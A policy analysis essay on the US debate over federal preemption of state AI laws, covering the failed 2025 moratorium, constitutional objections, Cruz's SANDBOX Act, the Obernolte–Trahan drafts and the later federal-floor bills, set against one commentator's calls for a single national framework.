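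Supporters also hoped that a pause would make a federal law easier to pass. Obernolte argued that states had grown attached to their own privacy laws and then obstructed a national one, so Congress should act before the same happened with AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, give reasons to expect the opposite. In their account, Congress has usually acted when companies feared a growing number of state rules more than one federal rule. Food manufacturers, for example, lobbied for national nutrition labels once many states began considering their own. By removing that fear, a moratorium would have taken away much of the industry's reason to accept federal regulation. Pressure from the states doesn't always work, as the privacy example shows, but Congress seems less likely to legislate if that pressure is absent for ten years.

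### Child safety and fraud

Forty state attorneys general called the moratorium's likely effect "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms from AI. They said it would affect hundreds of existing and proposed laws from both parties, in a passage the Senate Commerce Committee reproduced in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of Trump's bill but wrote that the moratorium threatened to undo the states' work against the misuse of AI.

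Supporters again answered that general laws would remain. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, listed laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product defects. That answer covers many of the frightening examples. Using a cloned voice to swindle a pensioner is still fraud, and under the criminal exemption states could still have prosecuted people who make abuse images with AI.

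That answer is weaker for rules that try to prevent harm and rely on civil penalties. At a House hearing the day before the floor vote, members discussed a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had let a lawsuit against the company proceed, so a court could at least consider the case after the boy's death. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that states need to prevent such cases. A rule requiring safeguards in companion chatbots has to mention AI, and the House text would probably have blocked it unless it carried a criminal penalty.

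Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws instead. For example, a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so the state probably couldn't have enforced that change.

### The anti-commandeering objection

Some opponents thought the House text was unconstitutional. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court derives from the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. Congress had neither banned betting nor given anyone a right to offer it, so the law was only a command to the states. Just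 Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued that the AI moratorium had the same defect, because it regulated no private conduct and came with no federal framework for AI.

Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, gives the fullest reply in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard is constitutional but a bad idea. The paper notes that the 1978 airline law also tells states what they may not do, and that the Supreme Court accepted it in *Murphy* because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. A moratorium could likewise give companies a right not to face state AI laws. Riggs adds that the Court has never struck down an explicit preemption clause on the ground that the accompanying federal rules were too limited.

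Just Security had anticipated this argument, replying that the airline law was part of a comprehensive federal scheme and that if every ban on state action created a private right, *Murphy* would forbid nothing. But the betting law gave no private person any new freedom, because it stopped states from lifting restrictions, while the moratorium would have stopped states from imposing restrictions. That difference favors Riggs's argument, though no court has decided the question.

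The objection also applies much less to the Senate version. Congress may attach conditions to money it offers states, provided the offer isn't coercive, so the dispute would have been about whether threatening $42.45 billion was coercive. Czerniawski asks for a federal law setting standards for AI companies, which would avoid the problem by regulating private conduct directly.

### What 99 to 1 means

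Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a "clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. It was a clear rejection of that text, but the margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision. According to Sentinel Colorado, he said the five-year deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that Trump had called it "terrific." A sponsor's guess about a vote that never happened is weak evidence, but Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also reported momentum behind the deal before Blackburn withdrew her support.

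Once it collapsed, even senators who liked the moratorium had reason to vote for its removal. The Senate passed the tax bill by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. Republican leaders had no votes to spare, and removing the moratorium eliminated "a major sticking point" for some conservatives, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove it were probably trying to save the bill.

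The vote shows even less about preemption in general. Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed preemptive legislation, such as national rules on children's safety and privacy online. She objected to the order of events, so she could consistently vote for a federal law that replaced state ones. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors restraint by the states, read too much into the vote in the other direction. Loesel called it "a yellow light" warning states to be careful, but the senators only deleted a provision.

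Czerniawski wrote that by removing the pause "we've opted for a patchwork approach." That misdescribes the vote, which left the law as it was. Many senators wanted federal rules first. His more useful claim is that Congress could still pass a national law, and Blackburn's statement supports it. But such a law would be harder to pass than the moratorium, because outside reconciliation it would need 60 votes in the Senate. Bullock concluded in late 2025 that a new moratorium would have little chance unless it came with substantive federal AI policy.

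## The single federal framework he wants

In his July 2025 Washington Examiner op-ed, Czerniawski asked Congress for a law that would preempt "state AI model regulations," set clear national standards, and use a regulatory sandbox to encourage innovation while protecting consumers from harm. He also named two Republicans already working on federal AI policy, Senator Ted Cruz and Rep. Jay Obernolte. Both have since produced bills, which do very different things.

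Czerniawski calls his approach "unified and pro-innovation," but his op-ed doesn't say what the national standards would require, who would enforce them, or what safety duties the makers of frontier models would have. An op-ed doesn't need statutory language, but the question of enforcement is awkward for him because the FTC is the obvious federal agency to protect consumers, and he attacked it in 2023 for investigating OpenAI.

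### What a ban on state "model regulations" would leave in place

Read literally, his request covers only rules on AI development, although most of the op-ed's examples concern use. Congress would override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but would leave in place Illinois's law on AI in employment decisions, most state laws on election deepfakes, and California's law on delivery platforms. A start-up with a delivery app probably doesn't train a frontier model, so a federal law that overrides only model regulations would do little for it.

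He may have meant something broader, such as any state law aimed at AI. That would cover his examples, but it would also restore most of the House moratorium's scope and revive the objections to it.

In January 2026, Czerniawski signed an open letter with a group led by Americans for Prosperity. The signers asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws for a limited period, without saying which laws or how long. They wanted this pause to give Congress time to write a lasting framework, and said existing laws and federal agencies would still apply in the meantime. In the op-ed, he had asked for preemption and national standards in the same law. He has therefore supported both passing preemption first and passing it together with the standards. The order matters because a pause that comes first leaves a gap if Congress never writes the standards.

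### How a regulatory sandbox works

In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily waives or relaxes particular rules for a company while the company tests its product under agreed safeguards. Britain set one up for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The aim is to find out whether an old rule still makes sense for a new product. For example, Lawfare cites the Foundation for American Innovation's point that transportation rules often assume a human operator, which could slow the arrival of autonomous cars, ships and drones.

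Cruz introduced his version, the SANDBOX Act, on 10 September 2025. A company that builds or uses AI would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify a federal rule that hindered its work. OSTP would coordinate the review with the agency responsible for the rule. To get a waiver, the company would have to agree to reduce risks to consumers and safety. Each waiver would last two years, and IAPP reports that companies could extend it to as many as ten. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers, which it could use to decide whether to change the rules permanently.

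Public Citizen objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency didn't act within 90 days, and that OSTP's director could overrule an agency that said no. The first objection is especially serious because an agency that missed the deadline may not have assessed the risk at all, and a sandbox is supposed to involve supervision. The Abundance Institute praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. That has some merit, since a small company can run out of money while it waits for an answer. But the agency's silence at the deadline could instead count as a refusal that the company could appeal.

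A more basic limitation for Czerniawski's purposes is that the bill waives only federal rules. A company with a waiver from OSTP would still have to obey California and Colorado law. Another supporter, Alliance for the Future, said the bill would help avoid a patchwork of state laws, but it is hard to see how waivers of federal rules could do that. A sandbox of this kind could accompany preemption but couldn't replace it. Czerniawski asked for a sandbox two months before Cruz introduced the bill, so his request doesn't commit him to Cruz's terms. The Senate had taken no action on the bill beyond sending it to committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*.

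### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump's December 2025 order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and enlisted the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission. In a statement for the Consumer Choice Center, Czerniawski welcomed the order only as "ultimately a bridge" to a stable, long-term framework from Congress. He was right about its limits, because the task force has to persuade a court that existing law already forbids what a state has done, and a win would remove the state law without creating a national standard to replace it.

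The White House published its outline for a federal law in March 2026, according to AIPolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, which describes seven "pillars." Czerniawski said in the Consumer Choice Center announcement that the outline "strikes the right balance." Among its merits he listed respect for states' rights, protection of children, free speech, energy and a clearer federal role. He didn't say which state laws Congress should override, although that is the main point in dispute and "states' rights" means little without an answer.

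In the same statement he warned that "over-the-top" rules in a handful of states would bring consumer AI products "to a halt." That is hard to believe, because he began the sentence by noting that new products come out every day, and several states had already been passing AI laws for years.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte's bill came closest to the op-ed's literal proposal. In June 2026 he and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft combined national safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state rules for AI development.

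The duties follow California's SB 53 closely. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

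In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They would keep their general laws and their laws on AI use and deployment, and injured people could still sue under the common law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the draft would "federalize." State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties.

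The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office points out that this law has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to Google. AB 2013 would have supported Czerniawski's argument about small companies much better than food delivery apps do, because it covers those companies and regulates AI development.

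Bullock (2026), one of the draft's critics, makes the fullest case for it in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and states mostly can't. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no state agency has explicit power to set detailed standards for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Under the federal draft, CAISI could set minimum standards for audits, write rules on conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's license.

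He makes a similar point about California, where Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan. The state has no realistic way to demand a better one, while the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these plans.

Bullock also thinks the alternative to legislation is worse than people assume. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The department had to rely on powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process. Czerniawski made a similar complaint in 2023, when he said companies can't plan if an agency may suddenly reinterpret the law. This is a good argument for a federal statute whether or not state laws form a patchwork.

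### Bullock's objection

Even so, Bullock concludes the draft would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is too broad. He would accept Congress replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subject. But no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating," and he expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called.

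His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which involved a federal law barring states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain pig meat, and the Supreme Court held that the ban amounted to such a rule. The same reasoning could apply to state chatbot laws such as Idaho's, which regulates the companies that operate chatbots. If an operator could comply only by retraining the underlying model, a court might treat Idaho's law as a rule on development and block it.

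On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, and Czerniawski might welcome that. But Bullock also lists Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, partly because it forbids developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Czerniawski has praised Texas for its lighter approach. A federal law broad enough to override the state rules he dislikes could therefore also override some he recommends to other states.

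Trahan's office says the draft would preserve state laws on use and deployment, and the text contains an exemption for activities after deployment. Bullock may be too pessimistic about how courts would read it, but judges would have to apply the statute's wording. Bullock argues that if the sponsors meant the narrower version, a clarifying amendment would win the bill much more support.

He worries even more about laws that states haven't passed yet. The bar would have covered new development rules until about 2029, while the models and their risks kept changing. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Congress might have left its 2026 rules in place long after they became outdated.

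Other reactions were mixed. According to ITIF (2026), the Center for Data Innovation called the draft's core "a step in the right direction" but wanted clearer accountability for the auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

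Czerniawski's main statements on preemption all predate the draft and don't show what he would think of it. The draft includes the preemption he asked for and comes from a lawmaker he praised, but it also includes mandatory audits and large fines. He didn't say in those statements whether he would accept such terms in exchange for preemption.

### From broad preemption to none

In July Obernolte and Trahan offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors still wanted to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. But the bill would have barred states only from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would have preserved laws protecting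 minors and rules on how people deploy and use AI. This is close to the exchange Bullock had proposed. The bill would also have left AB 2013 in force, since summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk. Small developers would therefore have gained less from it than from the June draft.

Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The draft would have given companies the single national rule Czerniawski wants, but a government power to block releases is close to the licensing he opposed in 2023.

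By December 2026 preemption had dropped out of the leading proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

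The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast those companies increase their models' capabilities. FRONTIER, the mildest, would set no binding federal safety standards, but Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the bills most likely to get a hearing would add federal duties and leave states free to add their own.

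### A federal minimum or a uniform rule

Lawyers call a national minimum that states may exceed a "floor," and a rule that states may not exceed a "ceiling." The December bills would set floors. Over 130 organizations had asked for a floor in June, in a letter quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026): "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." They said they did not object to a national approach, but thought a ceiling would restrict the states during the technology's most important years.

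The best reason for a floor rather than a ceiling is that Congress may get the first version wrong and then fail to fix it. If federal rules turn out to be too weak, a state can add what is missing without waiting for Congress, and other states can see whether the addition works.

Czerniawski's strongest reply concerns rules on AI development, where a federal floor would still let Illinois or California set terms for people in Ohio. A strong floor might give those states less reason to go further, but it wouldn't stop them, as a uniform rule would. This advantage mostly disappears for rules on AI use, which companies can follow state by state.

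The June draft offered a compromise, a ceiling that would expire after three years. This would limit the damage if Congress got the rules wrong, and Trahan's office argued that the deadline would force lawmakers to revisit the issue. But companies would have had uniform rules only until about 2029, and if Congress did not act by then, states could have started making their own rules again. Czerniawski has asked for a stable, long-term framework but has also signed a letter calling for temporary preemption, so his record could support either position on such a deadline.

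A uniform rule also has to be good enough to justify giving up the states' power to improve on it. Steinhauser's test, that a national standard should protect as much as it preempts, is reasonable, but nobody can judge Czerniawski's proposal by it until he says what the standard would require.
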